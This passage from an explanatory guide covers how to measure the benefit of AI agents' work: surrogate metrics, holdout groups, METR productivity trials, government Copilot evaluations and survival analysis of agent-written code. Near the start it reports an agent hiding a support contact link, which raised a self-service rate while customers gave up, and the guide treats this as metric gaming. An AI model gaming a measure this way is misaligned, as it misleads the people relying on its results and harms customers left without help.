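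Neither measure separates the 300 customers who gave up from the 500 who solved their problem, because none of them called. The company has to ask them whether they solved it. The customers who gave up account for more than a third of the calls avoided.

The agent may not have intended this. But if its brief had told it to raise the self-service rate, hiding the link would have been an easy way to do so. Sigerson and colleagues call this metric gaming. One of the workshop's experts described a platform that finds that activity on day 7 correlates with activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer indicates that people have found a reason to come back.

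Selecting among versions can have the same effect even if no one aims at the measure. If the company has an agent write ten versions of the pages and keeps the one with the highest self-service rate, it favours versions that hide the telephone number as well as versions that explain things better. This kind of selection is tempting because agent work is cheap. The company can reduce the risk by stating the objective in the brief but leaving out the exact measure. It can also add a second measure that hiding the number would make worse, such as how long a test reader takes to find it.

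### Forecasting what stakeholders will think

Large projects are rarely similar enough to learn a surrogate index from past ones. Turner and Zolin instead developed questions that a manager can use during a project to forecast how stakeholders will judge the result after months or years of use. In a study with 152 managers of large projects, they developed scales, which are sets of questions whose answers combine into a score. Two scales measure factors that help a project succeed, and seven measure stakeholder satisfaction.

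The seven scales are useful for agent work because they divide satisfaction into several parts. A single self-service rate can't show whether the finance director, the editor, the support staff and the customers are each satisfied. The company could ask each group a few questions in the first weeks. The support staff would probably have known about the problem with the contact link before it showed in any of the figures, because callers would have complained to them.

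The scales are limited as surrogates because managers supplied the data, and they may misjudge what other stakeholders will value. The scales also predict satisfaction, which can differ from benefit. For example, a finance director may be pleased with a saving that came from customers giving up. A stronger test would compare the early scores with what the stakeholders themselves said years later.

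### Choosing and retiring a surrogate

The procedure below suits work that a company repeats. For a one-off job with no similar past work, the company can rely on the short-run version of the benefit and early answers from stakeholders, and treat its forecast of the later benefit as a guess.

1. Start with the short-run version of the benefit, such as calls per customer in the first full month. Add another measure if the benefit arrives too late or too rarely to count early. Write down how the agent's work should move that measure and why the benefit should follow.

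2. Try the measure on past work of the same kind. Use only the early figures to decide what the company would have done, then compare those decisions with the later results. If the past work includes small experiments, beware of chance differences between groups. A group that happens to contain few callers will have both a high self-service rate and few calls, which makes the link between them look stronger than it is. Measuring the rate in one random half of each group and the calls in the other half removes this error.

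3. Look for ways to raise the measure without producing the benefit, and for people whose results it misrepresents. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes a method for scoring an existing surrogate's reliability and finding the groups of users for whom it fails. On the help pages, customers with unusual problems are an obvious group to check.

4. Before launch, record the forecast, its likely range and the decision that each result would lead to. The help-page company could require a forecast of at least 1,500 fewer calls, twice what it needs to recover its costs in a year. The forecast of 2,000 would have passed, and the actual 800 would still have just cleared the 750 needed.

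5. Follow some jobs until the lagging measure arrives, and choose them at random. A company that follows only its most promising jobs will not learn how often the surrogate rejects good work or misses harm.

6. Give the lagging measure more weight as evidence on it builds up. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, combines the estimated effect on the surrogate, *P*, with the estimated effect on the target, *Y*, into a single score, *aP* + (1 − *a*)*Y*. The best value of *a* is higher when the surrogate is good and lower when the experiment is large. With the settings of Chou's simulation, the formula gives the surrogate about 93% of the weight when each group has 1,000 people and about 11% when each has 20,000. The exact weights depend on the units of the two measures.

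7. Stop relying on the surrogate if later results fall outside the forecast range, or if people or agents have started to aim at it. Check it again when the kind of work or the agent's model changes. Any replacement has to pass the same test on past work. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix compared a new surrogate with its existing one on 123 past tests before adopting it. The 21-day self-service rate needs such a test too, because the company chose that window after it knew the answer.

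## Separate the agent's effect from what would have happened anyway

In months 10 to 12, customers with the agent's help pages made an average of 0.192 support calls each per month, down from 0.22 in the year before the rewrite. That fall of 0.028 is 85% of the reduction the company wanted, but calls might have fallen without the new pages.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the agent's work. Nobody can observe it, because a customer can't have the old pages and the new ones in the same month. The company has to estimate it from other customers or other months, and then subtract:

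change since the baseline = agent's effect + change that would have happened anyway

For the help pages, the agent caused 0.008 of the 0.028 fall, and the other 0.020 would have happened anyway.

The right comparison depends on what the company would have done without the agent. If it would have kept the old pages, it should compare the new pages with those. If it would have paid a writer £30,000 to do the same job, it needs to know how the writer's pages would have done, which a comparison with the old pages wouldn't show.

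### Assigning tasks at random

The most reliable way to estimate what would have happened without the agent is to assign it to tasks or users at random. Apart from the agent, the two groups then differ only by chance, and chance matters less as the groups get larger. A company with 200 software faults could list them all, toss a coin to assign each one to an agent or to its staff, and compare how many in each group had returned six months later. It should count each fault in its assigned group, even if an engineer took over when the agent got stuck, because otherwise the agent's hardest cases would be counted in the staff's results.

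*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind run at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Fixing the task list first mattered because AI can raise the number of lines of code or pull requests just by making code longer or splitting work into smaller pieces.

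The researchers estimated the percentage change in completion time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%.

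The raw averages differed by more (34%) because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The researchers corrected for this using the developers' forecasts. A company that runs a similar trial should therefore record how hard each task looks before assigning any.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well, and worked on large, complex code. The AI was unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. These causes may not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code, and the slowdown is now a historical result because the study tested tools from the first half of 2025.

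The finding about people's beliefs is probably more durable. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged AI's effect on those times, which they could estimate only by imagining a version of the task they never did.

### Later trials with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that gain most from AI.

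Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

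*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. The overall speed-up in the data was about 6%, and the adjusted figure was about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favoured a large effect. This helps show how much the selection might matter, but the adjusted figure still depends on guesses about people who were not in the trial.

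METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since everyone did the same task, nobody could hold back tasks that suited AI. But the result is narrower because the pilot compares two models, not AI with no AI, and because the researchers chose the task, so the pilot can't show whether AI leads people to choose better or worse work.

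Companies that use agents will face the same difficulty. Once managers rely on an agent, few will agree to give it up for a randomly chosen half of their jobs, so the best time for a randomized trial is early, while working with and without the agent are both still normal.

### What users believe they saved

It is much easier to ask people how much time an agent saved them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median answer was that AI made it 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question.

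AI's effect on speed can differ from its effect on value because people take on different tasks when some become faster to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. The researcher would have given up at most two hours of other work to have it, so the gain is at most one hour. Counting nine hours saved would overstate the gain, because the researcher would never have spent ten hours on the dashboard. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) therefore separates AI's effect on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and on the value of their work.

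Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

Replacing the worker's memory with a model's estimate doesn't solve the problem. A METR researcher had a model read 5,305 transcripts of seven colleagues' work with Claude Code and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each. The implied time savings factors ranged from 1.5 to 13. METR (2026) treats these as a soft upper limit, partly because people wouldn't have done some of the work without AI. For one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in eight pull requests. In this case the workers' own estimates were lower than the model's.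 Epoch AI has the same reservation about its own time-savings figures, since engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

A British government evaluation shows how much a reported time saving can shrink. The Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 staff a licence for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, from October to December 2024, and published the results in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Users recorded in a diary how long each task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The evaluators counted the time spent as a loss if users hadn't used the output or had done the task only because they had Copilot. They also timed 11 people, some with Copilot and some without, on short invented tasks. The table compares the diary results with those from the most similar timed tasks.

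| Task | Hours saved, as reported | Hours saved, adjusted | Timed with Copilot, minutes | Timed without, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 1.6 | 0.8 | 12.6 | 41.6 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 | 25.0 | 20.6 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 | 10.8 | 18.5 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.5 | 7.7 |

The adjustment is harsh, because a task that someone does only thanks to Copilot may still be worth something. It also doesn't correct users' guesses about how long tasks would have taken without Copilot. Data analysis had one of the largest reported time savings, but in the timed sessions people with Copilot were slower and less accurate at it. The department concluded that reporting bias had little effect on its results. That is hard to accept when the results for two of the four timed tasks didn't match the diary. However, each group had only two or three people,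 so the timed results could easily be due to chance.

The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, and colleagues without a licence had noticed no improvement. Some users spent the time on policy work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. Copilot may have raised productivity without the evaluators detecting it, because the department had collected little data on the question and none from before the pilot.

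It could also have run a real experiment. About 300 of the licence holders were staff it had picked at random, so it could have measured the same piece of work, such as the time to answer a routine enquiry, for them and for similar staff it had not picked.

The Department for Work and Pensions went a little further in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), surveying a comparison group as well as 1,716 users and analysing the answers statistically. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports an average saving of 19 minutes a day. A comparison group helps account for changes that affected everyone, but a survey still records how much time people think they saved.

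### A holdout group for the help pages

A holdout group is a randomly chosen group that stays on the old arrangement for comparison. It suits work that serves many users at once, where the company can't randomize individual tasks but can control who sees the result. Before launch, the help-page company randomly picked 10,000 of its 100,000 customers and kept showing them the old pages. In months 10 to 12, the holdout customers averaged 0.200 calls a month, compared with 0.192 for the other 90,000.

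The holdout customers' calls fell by 0.020 without any new pages. Whatever lowered their calls should have affected the other customers equally, so the company doesn't need to know the cause. The pages account for the remaining 0.008 of the other customers' drop, which is 24% of the target.

Chance also affects this difference. If calls arrive independently and at a steady rate, the number in a month follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, is then

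√(0.200/10,000 + 0.192/90,000) ≈ 0.0047

for one month. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side, so a single month with a difference of 0.008 would be compatible with anything from a slight rise in calls to a fall of 0.017. Three independent months reduce the standard error by a factor of √3, to about 0.0027, and the interval becomes roughly 0.003 to 0.013.

| Estimate | Fall in calls per customer | Fewer calls a month, all customers | Monthly saving after upkeep |
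|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 0.028 | 2,800 | £14,800 |
| Holdout, low end | 0.003 | 300 | −£200 |
| Holdout, central | 0.008 | 800 | £2,800 |
| Holdout, high end | 0.013 | 1,300 | £5,800 |

The pages probably reduced calls, but it is uncertain whether they will repay their cost within a year. That would take 750 fewer calls a month, which is close to the middle of the interval. The before-and-after figure is well outside the interval.

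Real data would be noisier. A customer with a faulty router may call four times in a week. Some customers call far more than others every month, so if the holdout group happens to contain too many of them, waiting another month won't correct the imbalance. A local network failure can also make hundreds of people call on the same day. If the variance were three times the mean, the interval for three months would run from about −0.001 to 0.017, and the company could no longer rule out that the pages had done nothing. To avoid false confidence, the company can add up each customer's calls over the three months and calculate the standard error from how those totals vary. It can also adjust for each customer's calls in the year before, which removes some of the noise from frequent callers.

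About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the small holdout group. Splitting the customers equally would have given almost the same precision in one month as the company got in three. But it would have left 50,000 people on the worse pages, leading to about 400 extra calls a month, costing about £2,400, compared with 80 calls costing £480 for the smaller group.

The comparison also depends on keeping the old pages up to date. Without the agent, the company would have corrected them when the product changed. If nobody does this for the holdout group, its customers will call more and the agent's pages will look better than they are. But if support staff send holdout customers links to the new pages, the two groups become more alike and the estimated effect shrinks.

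### When a holdout is unfair or impossible

Until the results arrive, nobody knows which group is better off, so the common objection that a holdout group misses out on an improvement may be wrong. Here, the holdout customers at least kept the old contact button. But sometimes the objection is strong enough to rule out a holdout. If the agent's pages warn that a router can overheat, every customer should see the warning at once, and a public body can't knowingly leave some people with wrong advice about their benefits.

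If everyone must get the new version eventually, the company can introduce it in stages, in random order. Customers who are still waiting are the comparison group for those who already have it. This is easier to defend than a permanent holdout, and companies often launch products this way anyway. It works badly for slow benefits, though. If the last customers receive the pages in month 8, nobody is left to compare with in months 10 to 12. A standard regression can also mislead, because it uses early groups as a comparison for later ones. If the pages are still becoming more useful to the early groups, the regression subtracts part of that gain from the later groups' result.

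The company can also leave the new pages open to everyone and invite a random half of customers to use them. Suppose the invitation raises the share of customers who use the pages by 20 percentage points and lowers average calls by 0.002 a month. Dividing 0.002 by 0.20 gives an average fall of 0.010 calls a month among customers who used the pages because they were invited. This assumes that the invitation affects calls only through the pages, which would be false if it also reminded people that they could call.

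Some work can't be split into randomised groups. A company moves its database once, for everyone, and a business with five clients has too few to randomise. Both have to look for a non-randomised comparison instead.

### Comparing changes over time

A difference-in-differences estimate takes the change in a group that received the agent's work and subtracts the change in a group that did not. The groups may start at different levels, but the estimate is valid only if they would have changed by the same amount without the agent.

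Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used this design on 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times or not at all. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of finished issues (pieces of work that reach the live product) did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The issues hadn't become longer either, judging by a model's predictions from their contents. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, which resembles the bottleneck Demirer and colleagues found between code and releases.

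The result depends on the assumption that early adopters were not already on a different path. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks, legal approval and pilots delay adoption by amounts that have little to do with a firm's growth. That is plausible, but a firm that expects a busy year may speed up the approval. Researchers can check whether the firms moved in parallel before adoption, but not whether they would have continued to do so without the agent.

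If the help-page company had no holdout, it could still compare two kinds of call, because support staff recorded callers' reasons before the rewrite and can do so again.

| Reason for the call | Baseline, calls per customer | Months 10 to 12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A problem that a page could solve | 0.066 | 0.055 | −17% |
| Anything else | 0.154 | 0.137 | −11% |

If both kinds of call would have fallen by the same percentage without the new pages, the pages account for the gap of nearly six percentage points, or about 0.004 calls per customer. That is half of the holdout estimate. The small contact link also discouraged calls from customers whose problems no page could solve, so the pages had lowered the comparison calls too. The result also depends on whether the declines are compared as percentages or in absolute terms. The second kind of call fell by 0.017 per customer and the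 first by 0.011, so an analyst comparing absolute declines could wrongly conclude that the pages had increased calls.

A plain before-and-after comparison is weaker still, because it assumes that nothing else would have changed. Companies often order a rewrite after an unusually bad quarter. Calls would then probably have fallen whatever the agent did, since an extreme quarter is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Using a full year as the baseline helps correct for this, and comparing the same months in each year helps correct for seasonal changes. A before-and-after comparison is good enough when the measure was steady for a long time and the effect is large and immediate. For example, a holdout group is unnecessary if a script crashed every night for a year and has run without fault since the night an agent repaired it.

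### One-off work with no comparison group

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed contribution analysis around 2000 for public programmes that had no credible comparison group. The evaluator first writes down the steps by which the work should lead to the benefit, and what else could produce the same result. The evaluator then gathers evidence on each step and each rival explanation, and writes an account of what the work contributed. Critics look for weak points in the account, and the evaluator collects more evidence on those and revises it. A good case shows that the work happened as planned, that the expected steps followed, and that the rival explanations can't account for the whole result. This usually supports a judgement that the work made a difference, but only sometimes an estimate of how much.

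For example, a company's agent might move a database to reduce hosting costs, after which the monthly bill falls from £50,000 to £38,000. The hosting firm cut its prices by 10% in the same year, which explains about £5,000 of the fall, and the itemised bill shows that deleting old records saved another £3,000. That leaves about £4,000. The agent's work is a convincing explanation for most of this remainder if the server logs show that the company needed fewer machines from the week of the move, but not if the number of machines fell two months earlier.

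METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) follows a similar logic, though METR does not present it as contribution analysis. METR had no version of Anthropic working without AI to use as a comparison. Its team spent 11 weeks examining performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

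The estimate is very uncertain. The new pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it for weak points. The redaction matters more here than it would in a randomised trial because the result depends so heavily on the evaluator's judgement.

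The main danger of contribution analysis is that a capable writer can make almost any result fit the story. The company should therefore list the rival explanations before the results arrive, and have someone who did not commission the agent argue for them. A benefits dependency network drawn before the work began shows the expected steps from the agent's work to the benefits.

### Sharing the credit

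None of these designs isolates the agent's effect if other people worked on the same thing. The difference of 0.008 is the combined effect of the agent's pages, the web team's redirected links, and the editor's corrections in the months after launch. If a second agent checked the first one's drafts, the difference includes the effect of those checks too.

To divide the credit between the agent and the editor, the company would need to know what each achieves alone. Suppose the agent's uncorrected pages would have cut calls by 0.002, as would the editor's corrections to the old pages, but together they cut calls by 0.008. Without either one, the reduction would be 0.006 smaller, so each could claim three-quarters of the result, and the two claims would add up to more than the total.

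The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, solves this by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. The agent adds 0.002 if it comes first and 0.006 if it comes second, an average of 0.004. The editor gets the same, so the shares now add up to 0.008. But the calculation requires a result for every combination of contributors, including none of them. Two contributors require four versions of the help pages, and five require 32, which is impractical for a company to run.

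The company seldom needs to divide the credit fairly, because most decisions concern one contributor at a time. A fair division matters when people's pay depends on it. If the editor is staying anyway, the agent is worth 0.006, and the company can estimate this by giving some customers the agent's pages with the editor's corrections and others the old pages with the same attention from the editor. To find out whether the checking agent is worth its cost, the company can switch it off for a random half of the pages and compare the calls about the topics each half covers.

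## Follow delivered work while it is in use

A holdout group can show that the new help pages prevented some calls, but not how often the editor had to correct the pages or which ones nobody opened. To learn both, the company has to record what happens to each page after delivery.

Software is the easiest kind of work to follow, because most developers store their code in Git, a system that logs every change with its date and author. Researchers can find out when someone later changed a line that an agent wrote, and often why. They have followed some agents' code for about a year after projects accepted it, longer than they have followed any other kind of agent work.

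### How survival analysis works

Survival analysis studies how long it takes from a known starting time until some event, which may never happen. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) measure the time from when a project merges the pull request containing a line of code until that line is first changed or deleted. Lines still unchanged when the data end are censored, meaning that the researchers know only that each one lasted at least that long.

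Suppose a company follows 100 software fixes by its agents. Developers change 10 of them on day 30 after delivery. The records for another 20 end between day 30 and day 90 because the agents delivered those fixes recently. On day 90, developers change 14 of the remaining 70.

A naive count finds 24 changed fixes out of 100 and puts survival at 76%, as if the 20 recent fixes were certain to reach day 90 unchanged. Leaving those 20 out gives 56 survivors out of 80, or 70%, but ignores the fact that all 20 lasted beyond day 30. The Kaplan-Meier method uses each fix for as long as the company followed it, and multiplies the shares that survived each step:

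(90/100) × (56/70) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

In general, if developers change *d*ᵢ items at time *t*ᵢ, when *n*ᵢ items are still unchanged and under observation, the estimated survival to time *t* is

S(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ), multiplied over every *t*ᵢ up to *t*

A plot of S(*t*) is a Kaplan-Meier curve, which starts at 1 and steps down at each change. It is accurate only if the items that leave observation would have fared like those that stay. If the company gave its agents a better model two months ago, recent fixes may last longer than old ones, and the estimate of 0.72 would then be too low for the recent fixes.

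To compare two groups, researchers use the hazard, the chance that an item still unchanged today will change in the next short period. If developers change 10 of every 1,000 unchanged human lines in a week and 12 of every 1,000 unchanged agent lines, the hazard ratio is 1.2. A method called Cox regression estimates this ratio over the whole follow-up period. If the ratio stays constant, then

S(agent) = S(human)^(hazard ratio)

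so if 72% of human fixes survive to day 90, a hazard ratio of 1.2 implies that 0.72^1.2, or about 67%, of the agents' fixes do.

The reason for a change matters too. Suppose that 4 of the 10 early changes and 7 of the 14 later ones corrected a mistake, while the others added features. The chance that a fix is corrected by day 90, before anyone extends it, is then 4/100 + 0.9 × 7/70 = 0.13, and the chance that it is extended first is 6/100 + 0.9 × 7/70 = 0.15. These add up to the 28% that did not survive. Statisticians call corrections and extensions competing risks because only one of them can be the first change to a fix.

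### What happened to agents' code

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked the lines that people and agents added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. At the end, about 76% of the agents' lines were unchanged, compared with 66% of the human lines. But the agents' lines were newer on average, so developers had had less time to change them. After accounting for the lines' age and comparing lines within the same project, Xia and Miller found no clear difference in how quickly developers changed the two kinds of code (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% interval 0.85 to 1.45).

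The reasons for the changes did differ. Agents' lines had a 46% higher rate of corrective maintenance (fixes for bugs or security problems, and reverts) than human lines, although the interval runs from 2% to 108%. By 180 days after merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones. The relative difference is large, but it amounts to 13 extra lines in every 1,000. Agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to agent-written code, so people did not do all of the extra work.

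Projects varied widely around this average, with agents' code changing much faster than human code in some and much more slowly in others. Xia and Miller tested whether six project features could explain the variation, and only the share of pull requests merged without any review was statistically significant. Each extra 10 percentage points in that share was associated with a hazard ratio about 6% higher for agents' code. This ratio covers changes of every kind, not just bug fixes. All six features together explained only 6% of the variation, and projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways. Reviewing agents' code is still sensible, but this result is weak evidence of how much later work a review saves.

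Pooling data from several agents can also hide differences between them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) checked 26,283 merged pull requests from five agents and from people for signs that developers had undone them within 90 days.

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
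| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differ from people by more than chance could easily explain. This does not show that Codex writes more durable code, because developers choose which agent gets which task, and the projects also differ. All the human pull requests come from projects that also used agents, but those projects supplied fewer than 10,000 of the agents' pull requests, so at least 8,000 of the Codex ones must come from other projects.

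The revert measure is also rough. Kraishan searched the later history of the file that each pull request changed most and flagged commit messages that looked like reverts. Some of those reverts may have undone a different change to the same file, which could partly explain why even the human rate is above 11%.

Kraishan's other main measure is the number of later commits to that file for every 100 lines in the original pull request. Claude Code had the lowest figure, but its typical pull request was several times larger than the others'. Three later commits give a score of 6 for a 50-line change and 0.6 for a 500-line change, so this measure favours agents that deliver work in large pieces.

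### How measurement can decide the verdict

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how much such results depend on the researchers' methods. They returned to the code from their earlier study, 854,139 lines that 2,802 pull requests had added to 215 projects. The projects had merged all of it before August 2025, and the researchers followed it until the end of that year. They compared human code with code from two groups of agents. Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code work under varying degrees of developer supervision, while Devin takes on whole tasks.

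They varied nine choices any such study has to make: how to follow a line as the file around it changes, which files to include, whether to count lines or larger units, what counts as a change, how to classify the reason for it, whether to compare code within projects or across them, how to calculate uncertainty, how long to follow the code, and how to identify who changed it. They combined the options for five of these choices in every way the data allowed, which gave 88 analyses, 44 for each group of agents.

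Code from the supervised agents survived longer than human code in 24 of the study's 44 analyses. The difference was not significant in 19, and in one the agents' code was changed sooner. The estimated hazard ratio was below 1 in 42 of the 44. To test whether chance could produce this, the researchers shuffled the labels "agent" and "human" 500 times and repeated every analysis each time. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles gave as many results in the agents' favour. Copilot accounts for most of the effect. Within the same projects, its lines had a hazard ratio of 0.65, while the intervals for the other three agents all included 1.

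The conclusion about Devin depends on how researchers calculate uncertainty. If a developer reformats a file and changes 1,000 of Devin's lines at once, an analysis that treats every line as independent counts this one decision as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. Clustering the standard errors by project corrects for this by allowing outcomes for lines in the same project to be correlated.

In one analysis Devin's hazard ratio was 0.896. The standard error of its logarithm was 0.008 with independent lines and 0.38 with clustering. The 95% interval is

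0.896 × e^(±1.96 × standard error)

which gives 0.88 to 0.91 in the first case and 0.43 to 1.89 in the second. The first interval seems to prove that Devin's code lasts slightly longer than human code. The second is compatible with developers changing it less than half as often, or nearly twice as often. A standard error almost 50 times larger means that more than 450,000 lines carried about as much information as 200 independent ones would.

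Of the 44 analyses of Devin's code, 22 compared it with human code across all the projects. When the researchers treated lines as independent, 15 of these 22 showed that Devin's code changed sooner. Clustering by pull request reduced the number to 9, and clustering by project reduced it to 3. About a third of the random shuffles produced at least 3. The other 22 analyses compared code within the same projects, and none showed a significant difference after clustering by project.

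That does not show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code. Only 31 projects contained code from both, so the comparison within projects could reliably detect only differences of about threefold or more. A single pull request, which added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme, also accounts for 42% of Devin's lines. Developers later changed fewer than 5% of the lines it added. Across projects, Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90 when every line counts equally and 1.19 when every pull request does. Leaving out the pdfme pull request raises the 0.90 to 1.42.

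These results describe agents from the first half of 2025, and some of the "human" code had help from AI. In a sample of 200 human pull requests, the researchers estimated that 5.5% showed signs of AI tool use that the original dataset had missed. The findings about method should stay relevant longer than those about particular agents.

### Instructions for following code

Rahman and colleagues end with a checklist of ten recommendations for researchers. A company that tracks its agents' code can use it too.

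1. Follow the line itself, not its position. Line 40 becomes line 41 when someone inserts a line above it. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 36% of the changes that a position-based method reported were real, compared with 99% for a method that followed lines through moves and renamed files.

2. Leave out code that nobody maintains by hand, such as copied libraries and files that a tool generates. Including them raised the share of human lines that changed from 25% to 46.5%, mostly because of one large bundled file. Give results per line and per pull request. In Rahman and colleagues' earlier study, an invented project has one pull request of 10,000 lines, all later reformatted, and 99 of 10 lines each that nobody touches. Counting lines, 91% of the code changed. Counting pull requests, 1% did.

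3. Separate cosmetic edits from real ones. About 19% of edits to a line's content changed only its spacing. In one case a developer restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy an automatic check, and only 17 of those edits changed the code's structure.

4. Test the method that sorts changes by reason. Simple keyword rules label a change a bug fix if its message starts with "fix", even when it only tidies the layout. Three language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, and much better than the keyword rules did. When the models disagree, a person should decide.

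5. Compare agents' code with human code in the same project, and state how many projects contain both. One project may not be typical. In one, developers changed 17% of the supervised agents' lines and 93% of the human lines. In another, they changed 73% and 1%.

6. Cluster the errors by project. A company with only two or three projects has too few to do this reliably, and should treat any difference as a lead to investigate.

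7. Choose the follow-up period in advance and check which work it excludes. Requiring eight months of follow-up removed 62% of Devin's lines, including the pdfme pull request, and raised its hazard ratio from 0.90 to 1.70. The extra months had almost nothing to do with it.

8. Record who makes each later change, and state how you count them. A person who commits an agent's work under their own name can make the agent's share look too small.

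9. Check whether the hazard ratio changes over time. For the supervised agents it was 1.20 in the first 30 days, which could be due to chance, and 0.45 in the next 60.

10. Report the result under every reasonable combination of choices, so that readers can see whether it depends on one of them.

The fourth instruction affects the most worrying finding about agents' code, Xia and Miller's finding of extra bug fixes. This finding is plausible but not yet secure. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's approach to their own data, the hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 with keyword labels and 1.37 with labels from language models, and neither differed significantly from 1. Xia and Miller's classifier was probably better than simple keywords, because it used rules first and a language model for unclear cases, and its labels agreed very closely with a person's on 100 commits.

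Rahman and colleagues found that people made about 88% of the later commits that changed agents' code. The share is still 84% if every commit that names an agent as co-author is counted as the agent's work. Xia and Miller credit agents with nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines. Their data run five months later, when agents may have been doing more of the upkeep, but the two studies also cover different projects. A company that expects agents to maintain their own code should check its own records before it cuts maintenance staff.

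### What the next developer inherits

A line of code can stay in use for years while making the code around it harder to change. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in 806 open-source projects that had adopted the code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file and compared the projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file.

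The projects sped up only briefly. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and by about 15% in the second, with no significant gain after that. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely problems rose by 30%, a score for how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%, and both increases lasted. Much of this came from the projects having more code. After allowing for size, He and colleagues found no extra warnings, but the code was still about 9% more complex.

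They suggest that complex code slowed the developers down later. But they estimate that complexity would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel the speed gain, so it can't be the whole explanation. They think many developers also became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Projects continued to produce more in the months when someone was still editing the settings file, although people may be more likely to adjust their tools when they are busy. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors, and the tools are now old.

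A complexity score is itself a surrogate for what matters, the time the next developer loses. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured that time directly in an experiment with 151 people, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

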